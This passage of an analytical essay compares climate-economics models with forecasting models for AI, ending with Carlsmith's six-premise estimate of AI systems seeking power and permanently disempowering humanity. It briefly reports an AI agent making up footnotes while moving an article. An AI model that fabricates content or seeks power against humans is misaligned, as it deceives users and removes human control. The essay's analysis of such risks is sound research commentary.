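Pindyck has proposed such a method. He thinks the price depends mainly on the chance of a catastrophe, which IAMs can't estimate, so he would ask specialists about catastrophes directly. He would ask how likely a very large loss of output is, and how far the world would have to cut emissions to prevent it. The price is then

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{present value of the losses avoided}}{\text{total emissions cut}}$$

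*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical specialist who expects climate change to reduce world output by an average of 5% in 50 years, including a 5% chance of losing a fifth of output and a 4% chance of losing half. If emissions fell by 2% a year instead of growing by 2%, those two outcomes would become impossible and the average loss would fall to 2.3%. At a discount rate of 4%, the avoided losses are worth $89 trillion. Dividing that by the 1.1 trillion tonnes of emissions cut gives $81 a tonne.

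Pindyck's price is an average over all the tonnes cut, while DICE's is for one extra tonne today. The average is less sensitive to the discount rate because Pindyck discounts the future tonnes as well as the future losses. In his example, raising the rate from 2.5% to 6% lowers the price only from $121 to $65. But the average doesn't settle the ethical dispute about what one more tonne does to future people, because it doesn't measure the effect of a single tonne. The difference in definition may also explain part of the gap between his results and the official price.

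To find specialists, Pindyck searched for the most cited publications on climate change from the previous ten years in five fields, from economics to geology. In spring 2016 he emailed 6,833 of their authors. About 1,000 replied, of whom roughly 600 gave usable answers. Dropping outliers left 534, but only 386 of them had answered enough questions for him to calculate an individual price, which he did using a 3% discount rate for everyone.

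The respondents expected larger losses than DICE-2023 projects. On average, the economists put the most likely loss in 2066 at 8.6% of output, and the climate scientists put it at 12.1%. DICE-2023 gives a loss of 4.4% in 2100 under current policy. Pindyck also fitted a probability curve to all the answers, which implied a chance of about 26% that climate change would reduce world output by at least a fifth within 50 years.

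| Respondents | Method | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| All | Average of individual prices | $291 |
| Climate scientists | Average of individual prices | $316 |
| Economists | Average of individual prices | $174 |
| All | One curve fitted to all the answers | $209 to $295 |
| Those confident in their answers | One curve fitted to all the answers | $108 to $138 |
| Confident, with more outliers dropped | One curve fitted to all the answers | $67 to $86 |

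Nearly all of these prices were far above the official figure at the time, about $40. They also varied widely, with about a third below $100, many spread between $100 and $700, and a few above $1,000.

That spread is hard to reconcile with two of Pindyck's earlier claims. In 2015 he wrote that it should be "relatively easy" for climate scientists and economists to agree on such questions, or at least on a range of answers. He also wrote that anyone who has chosen a discount rate pretty much has a carbon price. In his own survey everyone had the same discount rate, but the prices still ranged from nearly zero to $1,800 because the respondents disagreed about the damage.

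The method also leaves choices to the analyst. Pindyck fitted three probability curves, with thinner or fatter tails. The price was $149 for the economists and $200 for the climate scientists with the thinnest tail, but $348 and $270 with the fattest, so the choice of curve determines which profession seems more worried. All three curves fit the answers about equally well. Pindyck had criticised DICE's damage function for the same weakness.

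Pindyck acknowledges the survey's other weaknesses. Only about 9% of the people he contacted gave usable answers, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply or may have exaggerated. Some natural scientists may not have known what counts towards a country's output. Because a probability can't be less than zero, careless guesses about a rare event tend to be too high. He also says the survey was not a true expert elicitation, in which an interviewer would have checked that each person understood the questions and followed up on the answers.

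The survey does improve on a single IAM in showing how much specialists disagree. DICE contains only one team's estimate of damage, while Pindyck's histograms show the range of opinion. But he has mostly moved the unsupported assumptions from the equations into the respondents' heads, where they are harder to examine. He lets specialists base their answers on an IAM, so some of the replies may come from DICE's own damage function. If a respondent gives a 20% chance of losing half the world's output, a critic can't find out which step of the reasoning produced that figure, and can only keep the answer or throw it out.

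Excluding answers lowers the price from more than $200 to about $80. Pindyck says that someone who drops the outliers and gives more weight to economists and confident respondents should choose about $80, while someone who counts every respondent equally should choose about $200. He writes that the right number "depends on one's view of expertise" and leaves the choice to the reader.

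## Did the numbers earn the authority they were given?

One way to judge the modellers' expertise is to check their old forecasts. Nobody can observe the social cost of carbon, but to calculate it an IAM projects emissions, temperature and economic output, which people can measure. The first version of DICE, from 1992, used data from the mid-1980s, so its figures for 2015 are forecasts about 30 years ahead.

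### DICE's forecasts for 2015

*Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (Nordhaus, 2018) and the DICE-2023 working paper (Barrage and Nordhaus) compare these forecasts with the outcome.

| Quantity in 2015 | 1992 model | Outcome, 2018 paper | Outcome, 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 399 | 400 | 402 |
| Industrial emissions (billion tonnes) | 42.3 | 35.7 | 36.5 |
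| Warming | 1.16 to 1.17°C | 0.85°C | 1.15°C |

The carbon dioxide forecast is the best of these. The air already held about 354 parts per million in 1990, so the model had to predict a rise of 46 to 48, and it missed by 1 or 3, depending on the paper. Extending the 1980s trend in a straight line would have given about 394, which is only slightly less accurate than DICE's forecast.

The temperature forecast was 36% too high according to a 2018 paper and almost perfect according to a 2023 paper, though the forecast itself had hardly changed. The 2023 paper, by Barrage and Nordhaus, measures warming from 1765, earlier than most researchers do, which probably explains most of the difference. A 30-year forecast of about one degree is hard to grade when the choice of starting point can change the result by 0.3°C.

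The model got the carbon dioxide right even though its emissions were 16% to 18% too high. Errors may have cancelled, but even a large error in emissions would have changed the carbon dioxide little, because most of the carbon in the air in 2015 was there before the forecast began. Nordhaus's 2018 paper allows a partial check, because he replaced the 1992 model's parts one at a time with those of DICE-2016. Correcting the emissions lowered them by 23% in 2015 but lowered the carbon dioxide by only 2%.

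For the same reason, the forecast was an easy test of the carbon cycle. Replacing the 1992 carbon cycle with the 2016 one changed the projected carbon dioxide in 2015 by 2%, so both versions would have passed, but it raised the projection for 2100 by 34%.

Errors clearly did offset each other elsewhere. The 1992 model's figure for world economic output in 2015 was 26% too low, and its emissions per dollar of output were 73% too high. Part of this is arithmetic, because economists later changed how they convert currencies, which made the world economy look larger and so lowered emissions per dollar. The model also overestimated the total heating effect of greenhouse gases and other influences by 24%, mainly because it assumed far too many chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which governments were phasing out under the Montreal Protocol. If the 2023 figure for warming is right, the model must have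 produced too little warming for a given amount of heating. If the 2018 figure is right, the heating error carried through to the projected warming.

The forecast of world output, which Barrage and Nordhaus called a "complete disaster", looks less inaccurate once the projected and actual figures use the same currency conversion. In the 2018 paper, which roughly adjusts for the change in conversion, the model projected $78 trillion and actual output was $105 trillion. The forecast for 2100 changed much more, with Nordhaus raising it from $219 trillion to $816 trillion between 1992 and 2016, mostly because economists stopped expecting growth to fade.

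The replacement exercise also shows why the social cost of carbon for 2015 rose from $5 to $31 a tonne. The new carbon cycle raised it by 66%, the new damage function by 59%, new welfare settings by 47% and a larger starting economy by 36%, and these effects multiply. Only the welfare settings are a choice about values, and without that change the social cost would have reached about $21.

Nordhaus concludes that the physical side of DICE has been fairly stable because scientists already understood it well in the early 1990s, and that most of the large revisions were economic. But changes to the carbon cycle raised the price more than any other change. Dietz and colleagues later found that the 2016 carbon cycle left too much carbon in the air, so part of the increase that looked like scientific progress came from a new error, which DICE-2023 had to correct.

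Nordhaus also compared the revisions with the modellers' own margins of error. Between 1992 and 2016, the projection for output in 2100 moved by 1.03 standard deviations, the projection for temperature by 1.22, and the social cost of carbon for 2015 by 0.93. We should expect revisions of about that size if the margins were accurate. However, he took most of the margins from the 2016 model, after the revisions had happened. A revision is also only the difference between two forecasts, so the true error in 2100 could be larger.

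### Solar panels and emissions

Detailed-process IAMs have a worse record on one of their main subjects, the cost of clean technology. In 2022, Rupert Way and three co-authors examined 2,905 IAM projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The actual decline was about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would cut the cost by 23% and the fastest by a little under half, but the actual cost fell by about 80%.

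A simple rule would have come closer. Engineers have known since the 1930s that the cost of many manufactured goods falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

$$\text{cost} = a \times (\text{total production})^{-b}$$

The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% per doubling, which corresponds to a *b* of 0.32. Installed solar capacity doubled about four times in the decade, so the rule gives a cost of 41% of the 2010 level. That is still twice the real figure, and a forecaster in 2010 would also have had to predict the doublings. But Way and colleagues had tested forecasting methods of this kind on the past costs of more than 50 technologies, and they applied them to batteries and wind power as well as solar. Many IAMs instead set a floor on costs or a limit on how fast a technology could spread.

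Some of this pessimism carries over into DICE, because its price for replacing all fossil fuels comes from detailed-process IAMs. That price falls by only 1% a year until 2050, and Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that it is high compared with some estimates for renewable energy. They also call the evidence that innovation responds to prices and regulation "overwhelming", yet technology in DICE improves at the same rate whatever governments do. If a carbon price makes clean technology cheaper, DICE overstates the cost of a strict policy.

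Emissions are harder to score. Nordhaus sets the 1992 model beside the "business as usual" scenario that the IPCC published in 1990. The IPCC scenario had emissions of 36.7 billion tonnes in 2015, close to the real figure for industry, but put the carbon dioxide in the air at 412 parts per million, about 11 too high. DICE had made the opposite combination of errors, with emissions too high and the carbon dioxide about right. (The comparison is rough, because the two emissions figures may not cover the same sources.)

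Many scenarios also can't be proved wrong by events. A "business as usual" scenario describes what happens if governments do nothing new, so if governments later act, as they did on CFCs, its makers can say that its condition didn't hold. Researchers can also change which scenario they treat as usual. In 2018 Nordhaus described RCP8.5, a scenario with emissions of about 95 billion tonnes a year in 2100, as the closest of the RCP scenarios to business as usual. The plan for the next round of climate simulations, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), bases its medium scenarios on current policy and reserves the high ones for exploring extreme risks.

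DICE does specify a baseline, but the baseline has kept changing. Its projected industrial emissions for 2100 were 79 billion tonnes in the 1992 version, 71 billion in the 2016 version and 92 billion in the 2023 working paper.

### What could modellers have learned from experience?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuitions. Kahneman had studied experts' mistakes, and Klein had studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two requirements for real skill. The environment must contain regular patterns, and people must be able to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Unlike chess players, people who forecast political events decades ahead meet neither requirement, however long they have been doing it.

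The parts of an IAM differ greatly by this standard:

| Part of the model | Regular patterns? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon cycle and temperature | Yes | Yearly measurements, and quick tests against large climate models |
| Cost of clean technology | Fairly | Yearly prices |
| Economic growth over a century | Few | Yearly figures, but a forecast takes decades to check |
| Damage at 3°C | Unknown | None so far |
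| Pure rate of time preference | It isn't a forecast | None |

Modellers have the least excuse for the errors in technology costs. Prices were public, the pattern was long established, and each year's figures showed that the projections were too high. The errors in the climate module were avoidable too, since anyone could have compared it with the large models that already existed. Errors about growth are easier to excuse. Nordhaus notes that the process behind productivity growth changes over time, so even a modeller who studied the past carefully might have learned the wrong lesson.

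Nobody has had a chance to become skilled at estimating damage at 3°C, however many damage functions they have written.

People can, however, learn to predict the model itself. Someone who changes a number in DICE sees the result within seconds, and the same change always has the same effect. This meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for developing skill, so long practice should make people very good at predicting DICE. The danger is that they may feel just as skilled when they move on to predicting the world. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals often have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others, that they may not notice where their skill ends, and that their confidence is a poor guide to how skilled they are.

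### Washington's changing price

The US government gave the social cost of carbon more authority than its forecasting record justified, and later withdrew it for reasons mostly unrelated to that record. The table shows the main official values.

| Year | Price per tonne | Discount rate | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | 3% | First price for use across the government |
| 2013 | $33 | 3% | Newer versions of DICE, FUND and PAGE |
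| 2017 | About $7 or $1 | 3% or 7% | Harm inside the United States only |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | Harm to the whole world again |
| 2023 | $190 (EPA) | 2% | New models and a lower discount rate |
| 2025 | None for most decisions | | Withdrawal |

The 2010 and 2013 figures are for a tonne emitted in 2010, and the later figures are for a tonne emitted in 2020, so part of the rise comes from the later emission date and from inflation.

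The 2013 increase is the clearest case of a scientific update. The interagency working group kept its discount rates, economic scenarios and assumptions about climate sensitivity, and only replaced the three models with their makers' latest versions. The price rose by a factor of 1.6.

In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the group by executive order and withdrew its documents. Agencies had to follow the White House budget office's general guidance from 2003, which focuses on domestic effects and uses discount rates of 3% and 7%. The EPA kept the same three models, and the price fell without any new finding about the climate. Leaving out harm to foreigners cut it by a factor of about seven at a 3% rate, and raising the rate to 7% cut it by a factor of about seven again.

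The narrower scope also required an estimate of the damage to Americans alone. One of the models, DICE, has no separate countries, so the EPA assumed that a tenth of its global damage would fall on Americans. Whether the government should count harm to foreigners is a political and legal question on which DICE's makers have no special expertise. One practical argument for counting it is that other governments may cut their own emissions in return, which would benefit Americans.

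President Biden revived the group on his first day in office, and within weeks his administration had reversed the change of scope. In February 2021 the group published an interim price of $51. This was the 2016 estimate of $42 adjusted for inflation, so the science behind it was five years old. Barrage and Nordhaus point out that the figure rested on older methods and was well below the $87 that DICE-2023 gives at the same discount rate.

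The EPA published its own estimate in December 2023, using the modular design that the National Academies had recommended. The jump from $51 to $190 looks like a large scientific correction, but most of it came from discounting. The old and new methods overlap at a rate of 2.5%, which makes it possible to split the change into steps:

1. In the old models, lowering the rate from 3% to 2.5% raises the price from $51 to $76.
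2. At 2.5%, replacing the old models with the new ones raises it from $76 to $120.
3. In the new models, lowering the rate from 2.5% to 2% raises it from $120 to $190.

The new models therefore raised the price by a factor of 1.6, about the same as in 2013, while the lower discount rate raised it by a factor of 2.4. Even the middle step isn't purely scientific, because the new method also ties the discount rate to economic growth. Some evidence supported the lower rate, since interest rates had fallen for decades, but relying on market rates is a value judgement.

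On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group again and withdrew its guidance. In the executive order, he cited weak science and politicisation, and told the EPA to consider dropping the calculation. In May 2025 the budget office told agencies to stop pricing greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it, and to do only the minimum where one did. For most federal decisions the price is therefore zero in effect, as it was in the fuel economy rules of 2006. Some of the criticisms in the order resemble Pindyck's, but his survey of specialists pointed to a price well above the official one, not to zero.

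Each of the two large model updates raised the official price by a factor of about 1.6. Changes in scope and discounting moved it by much more. New presidents made the biggest of these changes, so the price depended a good deal on who was in office.

### Central banks and the Kotz estimate

Central banks gave authority to a damage estimate in a different way, by building it into their climate scenarios. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that its members can use to test whether banks would survive heavy losses. In November 2024, seven months after *Nature* published the Kotz study, the network adopted the study's damage function for the fifth edition of its long-term scenarios. The network told users that the function reflected the latest scientific evidence and that estimated losses from warming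 had risen significantly (NGFS, 2024).

The network had good reasons to want a new function. The Kotz study covered changes in rainfall and in the variability of temperature as well as average warming. It also allowed a hot year to depress growth for some time but not necessarily permanently, a compromise between the level and growth effects that economists had been debating. The network's documents listed limitations, such as missing tipping points and missing adaptation. They didn't mention the faulty data from Uzbekistan or the overstated precision that later discredited the paper, because nobody had yet found those problems.

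When *Nature* published the critiques in August 2025, the network added a notice to the scenarios' web page, NGFS (2024), telling users that revisions to the study had "limited impacts on results". That was true of the central estimate, but the range had become much wider. The range matters to a bank supervisor at least as much as the central estimate, because a stress test examines how bad things could get.

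The retraction came on 3 December. In a statement the same day, NGFS (2025) left the scenarios in place, told users to bear the retraction in mind, and stressed that the scenarios were not forecasts. The affected results, listed in a cover note, NGFS (2025), include every estimate of economic losses from gradual warming, alone or combined with the costs of climate policy. Results that covered only the effects of climate policy were mostly unaffected, as were the separate short-term scenarios.

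The network also promised a new method by the end of 2026 and set up an independent scientific advisory committee. By late October 2026, NGFS's list of publications contained no new long-term scenarios. The committee seems a sensible addition, because the Potsdam institute where Kotz and his co-authors worked also helps build the scenarios, according to *NGFS VI*, a project page on PIK's website. The same institute can properly produce both a damage function and the scenarios that use it, but someone outside the institute should check the connection.

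The practical harm may have been small, because supervisors are slow to adopt new scenarios. *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, a guide by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, lists official stress tests by the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and four other authorities, all of which used earlier editions of the scenarios.

EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, the best-known defence of the field after the retraction, is only partly convincing. It argues that the institute's own estimates, from different data, match those of the Kotz study "in sign and order of magnitude", so the message for investors is unchanged. The separate data do help, since they rule out Uzbekistan as the cause. But the two ends of the revised study's range, losses of 6% and 31%, also have the same sign and are only a factor of five apart, and a bank that set aside money for one would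 be badly prepared for the other. The institute also mentions a criticism, published by an American banking lobby group, that the Kotz study added up delayed effects over too many years. Both organisations have a stake in the answer, and neither point will be settled until economists have reviewed the revised paper.

### Collecting scenarios at the IPCC

The IPCC's Working Group III, which assesses ways of cutting emissions, has tried to avoid this kind of choice. It relies mainly on detailed-process IAMs, but it doesn't pick a best model or run one itself. In *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, Nappo (2026) traces how this approach developed and describes its drawbacks.

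In 2000 the IPCC commissioned its own scenarios, 40 of them, chosen to cover a range of futures. As the models became more influential, critics objected to their hidden assumptions about technology and fairness. At a workshop in 2005, participants raised a conflict of interest, because the IPCC was both creating and assessing scenarios, and many of the modellers sat on the working group. The IPCC then withdrew from scenario-making in stages, and by 2014 it controlled neither the scenarios nor the baselines they started from.

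For its latest report, the IPCC's Working Group III invited anyone to submit scenarios. They had to cover certain basic quantities and match recent history, but one model could supply any number of them. The group received more than 2,000 global scenarios, and nearly 1,700 passed, from about two dozen IAMs. Working Group I, which assesses the physical climate, is much stricter. It accepts only approved experiments and limits what each model can contribute.

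As a result, the probability of an outcome can't be inferred by counting the scenarios that include it. If one team submitted 300 scenarios that all rely on carbon capture, and four other teams submitted 50 each that don't, capture would appear in 60% of the scenarios but in those of only one team out of five. Nappo writes that neither the average scenario nor the range containing the middle half can have any probabilistic meaning.

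Working Group III still draws conclusions when all the scenarios agree. Emissions peaked by 2025 in every scenario in its collection that had a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and the report presented this as a main finding. The argument is that many teams looked for workable routes, including routes with delayed action, and none found one with a later peak. Nappo considers this a reasonable inference, partly because the teams submitted their scenarios without seeing the whole collection.

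But the record on solar costs is a reason for caution. All 2,905 of those projections had costs falling by less than 6% a year, and all were wrong. Models that make solar power too expensive will tend to rely more on other ways of cutting emissions. The working group reported that most scenarios meeting the Paris targets need carbon capture and storage, and called for more research on it. If the models share an error that makes the alternatives look too expensive, part of that apparent need comes from the error.

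Nappo identifies two further problems with accepting whatever scenarios teams submit. The first is a lack of variety. About 90% of the scenarios start from the same "middle-of-the-road" story about population, growth and politics. Most of them put the world's population in 2100 at a little over 9 billion, while the United Nations' central projection at the time was nearly 11 billion. Few explore a world of regional conflict or heavy fossil fuel use, perhaps because low temperatures are hard to reach in models that start there, and teams may not submit failed runs. This doesn't weaken the finding that the Paris targets require fast action, since they would be even harder to meet in such a world. But a government deciding whether to build nuclear plants needs to know whether the plan still works if international cooperation breaks down, and few scenarios in the collection help answer that.

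The other drawback is that global and national studies are poorly connected. Nappo cites research on biofuels in Brazil, where sugarcane, mills and distilleries already support many jobs. Global IAMs mostly left this out, and the energy mix they recommended for Brazil was much like other countries'. A model with more detail on Brazil included the industry but left out savings that depend on what other countries do. Combining the two approaches would require someone to plan matching studies in advance, which isn't possible with an open call for submissions.

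The working group stays neutral by declining to choose the questions, which leaves modellers to choose them according to their funding, their interests and what their models can solve. This gives diplomats negotiating a global target what they need, but gives much less to a ministry planning for a difficult future in one country.

Nappo discusses two proposed reforms. Glen Peters and colleagues would have a central body organise planned comparisons, with agreed questions and a required spread of models and assumptions, while still accepting individual submissions. This would address both gaps, but the body would have to decide which questions matter, and that would bring back the charge of bias that the IPCC had tried to escape. Anna Pirani and colleagues would instead open the database while it is being filled, so that modellers could check it and add what is missing. The IPCC would then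 not have to choose the questions, but nobody would have a particular reason to fill the gaps. Teams could also adjust their scenarios to match those already in the database, which would make agreement among them weaker evidence.

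## Which models try to do for AI what DICE does for climate?

No model of AI covers everything that DICE covers for climate, from the cause of the harm to a recommended policy. GATE, the only one labeled an integrated assessment model, connects computing power to economic growth but leaves out catastrophe. Other models estimate the chance of a catastrophe but leave out the economy. A few economists weigh growth against the risk of extinction, but they assume a level of risk rather than model what causes it.

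### How GATE works

The research organisation Epoch AI built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) and described it in a technical paper, *GATE* (2025). Like DICE, the model has separate modules and a planner who looks for the best path for the world economy. Investment buys computer chips and research. More computing power lets AI do more kinds of work, which raises output, and the planner can spend part of that output on more chips.

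The first module measures "effective compute", the number of arithmetic operations that AI chips can perform multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms halve the operations needed for a task, that counts the same as owning twice as many chips. Software efficiency, *S*, improves with research spending, *R*:

$$\text{growth rate of } S = \theta \times S^{-0.32} \times R^{0.14}$$

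Here θ is a constant fitted to recent progress. Doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10%. Each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 20%, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Chips follow a similar equation.

The automation module converts compute into work. With the default settings, its main equation is approximately

$$f = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{\log_{10} C - 30.6}{36.5 - 30.6}$$

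where *f* is the share of tasks AI can do and *C* is the compute behind the most capable system. AI starts with 10% of tasks, and this share stays fixed until *C* reaches 10^30.6 operations. After that, each tenfold increase in *C* adds about 15 percentage points, and at 10^36.5 AI can do everything. The largest training run at the start of 2025 had used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Letting a trained system work for longer on each problem can replace some training, which raises *C* by a factor of about 300. It would still have to grow more than 200-fold before AI could do anything new.

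The production module is close to the one in DICE. Output depends on capital to the power 0.35 and labour to the power 0.65, but labour now includes AI "workers":

$$\text{labour} = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\,s}\,di\right)^{1/s}$$

*T<sub>i</sub>* is the number of people and AI workers doing task *i*. The number *s* measures how easily one task can replace another. It is always negative, which means the tasks people still have to do hold back everything else. Epoch AI sets *s* at −0.65 and allows values down to −5.

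The table shows how strong these bottlenecks are. It gives the most that output could rise, compared with an economy without automation, if the automated tasks have unlimited AI workers, people spread themselves evenly over the remaining tasks, and capital stays fixed.

| Share of tasks automated | Default bottlenecks (*s* = −0.65) | Strongest bottlenecks (*s* = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
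| 50% | 3.1 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 6 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

So a lot depends on the assumption that AI will eventually be able to do every task. If even a tenth of tasks always needed people, output would have a ceiling for any given amount of capital.

GATE's planner maximises welfare with the same kind of equation as DICE. It uses an elasticity of marginal utility of 1.45 and a pure rate of time preference of 5%, five times the rate in the DICE-2023 working paper. Epoch AI based the 5% on published rates for discounting *consumption*, which normally include an allowance for growth. GATE applies the rate to well-being and discounts for growth separately through the elasticity, so it seems to count growth twice. A lower rate would make the planner invest even more in AI.

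### A forecast its makers don't believe

On the model's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call this "extremely unlikely", although they helped develop the model. They had expected its bottlenecks to restrain growth more, but in the default run growth can exceed 20% a year once AI does 30% of tasks.

They therefore tried three optional changes: the planner ignored most of the wider benefits of research, the planner doubted that full automation was possible, and people couldn't move to new tasks when AI took over their old ones. With all three, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho didn't want to keep adding bottlenecks until the forecast looked reasonable, because they might then be forcing the model to produce the result they wanted, much as critics had accused DICE's makers of doing.

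The forecast also depends on very high investment. GATE's planner spends about $25 trillion on AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. That is over 100 times the roughly $200 billion that the technical paper gives for actual spending in 2024, which helps explain why the first 200-fold increase in compute happens so quickly in the model.

Events have not moved towards the forecast. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) described the economic effects of AI so far as muted. World growth has averaged about 3% a year, so it would have to rise nearly eightfold to reach the 2027 figure. In their podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand.

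GATE can differ from reality without being wrong, because its planner chooses what would be best for people, which may not be what they actually do. Potlogea and Ho take the missing trillions of investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that investors may see something the model leaves out. This makes GATE hard to test. The 1992 version of DICE was easier to test because it projected what world output would be, and its projection turned out too low.

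In its documentation, Epoch AI asks users to treat GATE's results as conditional forecasts and to trust the general patterns more than the numbers. Even the patterns may be hard for outsiders to check. GATE has more than forty parameters, and its optional parts can make the simulation unstable. When an Epoch AI researcher asked the coding tool Claude Code to rebuild the model from the paper, the copy projected much less growth than the original. The paper also gives the default limit on software efficiency as 10,000 in a table but as 100,000 in the explanation below it.

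### What the reviewers thought

The economist Ben Golub and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed GATE extensively, according to Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025). The reception on the economic side was warm. GATE distinguishes better chips, which help only those who buy them, from better software, which improves every chip already installed. This difference matters for investment, and earlier growth models had apparently left it out. The main reservation was that *s* never changes, so it can't represent the possibility that an AI system which makes experienced workers more valuable today will replace or supervise them in ten years.

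Greenblatt thought GATE's projections were far too conservative. Its fastest preset scenario was slower than the one Greenblatt considered most likely, and its assumptions in effect ruled out AI systems that work better or faster than people.

For GATE's research equation, Epoch AI starts from an estimate that software progress depends on the number of researchers to the power 0.4. It then lowers the exponent to 0.14, because research doesn't increase in proportion to spending. If AI systems did the research themselves, and their total effort rose in line with software efficiency, the growth rate of *S* would be proportional to *S* to the power 0.4 − 0.32, or 0.08. Progress would speed up by about 6% with each doubling of efficiency, whereas in GATE it slows by 20% if spending stays the same. The feedback could still fail if researchers ran short of chips for their experiments, which GATE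 doesn't model either. Potlogea and Ho say that the model can produce such an explosion in software only if the whole economy also grows by more than 1,000% a year.

Benzell and Fradkin concentrated on the step from compute to automation, which they considered the essential question and the least justified part of the model. They also noted that *s* is the same for every pair of tasks, so the model treats trimming hedges as equally good a substitute for driving a bus as for any other work. They were less fair about the 10% of tasks that AI can do at the start. Benzell had "no idea" where the figure came from, but it isn't arbitrary. The paper's appendix derives it indirectly, from the share of world output spent on computing and from research on past automation.

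GATE also doesn't model catastrophes. Its human population grows by 0.25% a year whatever the AI systems do. It has a setting for benefits of AI research that companies fail to capture, but none for harms that companies impose on others, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or escapes human control. Those harms could make slower development better. GATE therefore can't show whether investing $25 trillion in AI would be wise, just as cutting emissions would never be optimal in DICE without its damage function.

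### Forecasting when AI can do the work

GATE's timing probably depends most on its assumption that full automation needs 10^36.5 operations. That number comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by comparing it with the computation done by the human brain and by evolution. Epoch AI allows values from 10^33 to 10^41. If compute grows 100,000-fold per decade, which the technical paper treats as the current trend, it would take 16 years to grow from the low end of that range to the high end.

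GATE took its link between compute and automation from a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which also simulates how AI speeds up its own development. Greenblatt found it hard to tell what GATE added to Davidson's model. Both models need a figure for the compute at which AI can do everything, which nobody can measure until AI reaches that point.

Other forecasters extend a trend in what AI systems can already do. The research organisation METR estimates a system's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes half the time. The time needed to reach a longer horizon is

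$$\text{years} = \frac{\log_2(\text{target length} / \text{current length})}{\text{doublings per year}}$$

In February 2026, Epoch AI expected a horizon of about one day by the end of the year. That seems to have been about right, since the strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Going from an eight-hour day to a 2,000-hour working year takes eight doublings. That would take four years at two doublings a year, which is roughly the trend Epoch AI described, or two years at four doublings a year.

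This method doesn't require guesses about brains or evolution, but someone has to decide which tasks count. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, a gap of five to seven doublings, or about three years at the same pace. Test tasks also tend to be cleaner than real work. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks from many occupations, but this had no obvious effect on the economy. When the Epoch AI researcher asked an AI agent to move an article to a newsletter site, it copied the main text correctly but made up the footnotes.

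### Six steps to catastrophe

The best-known estimate of catastrophic risk uses much simpler mathematics. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to disaster into six premises. Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wanted to know how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each premise has a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

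1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at work such as science or strategy (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to use anyway (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
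5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying them gives the answer:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities draws on computer science, economics, politics and ethics, but he connects these fields only by judgement and uses no equations to set the probabilities. He calls the resulting estimate "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it from about 5% to more than 10%.

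Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews. Twelve reviewers gave an overall estimate, ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and the middle two were 2% and 3.5%. Later the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) reports their median answers. The table compares these with the answers of two reviewers near the extremes, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

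| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Loss of human power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
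| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The product of Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises is about two million times Thorstad's, but they hardly disagree about when powerful AI will be possible. Most of the gap comes from alignment difficulty, where their answers differ by a factor of 750, and from whether failures would grow into a complete loss of power, where they differ by a factor of 190. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore do little to close the gap.

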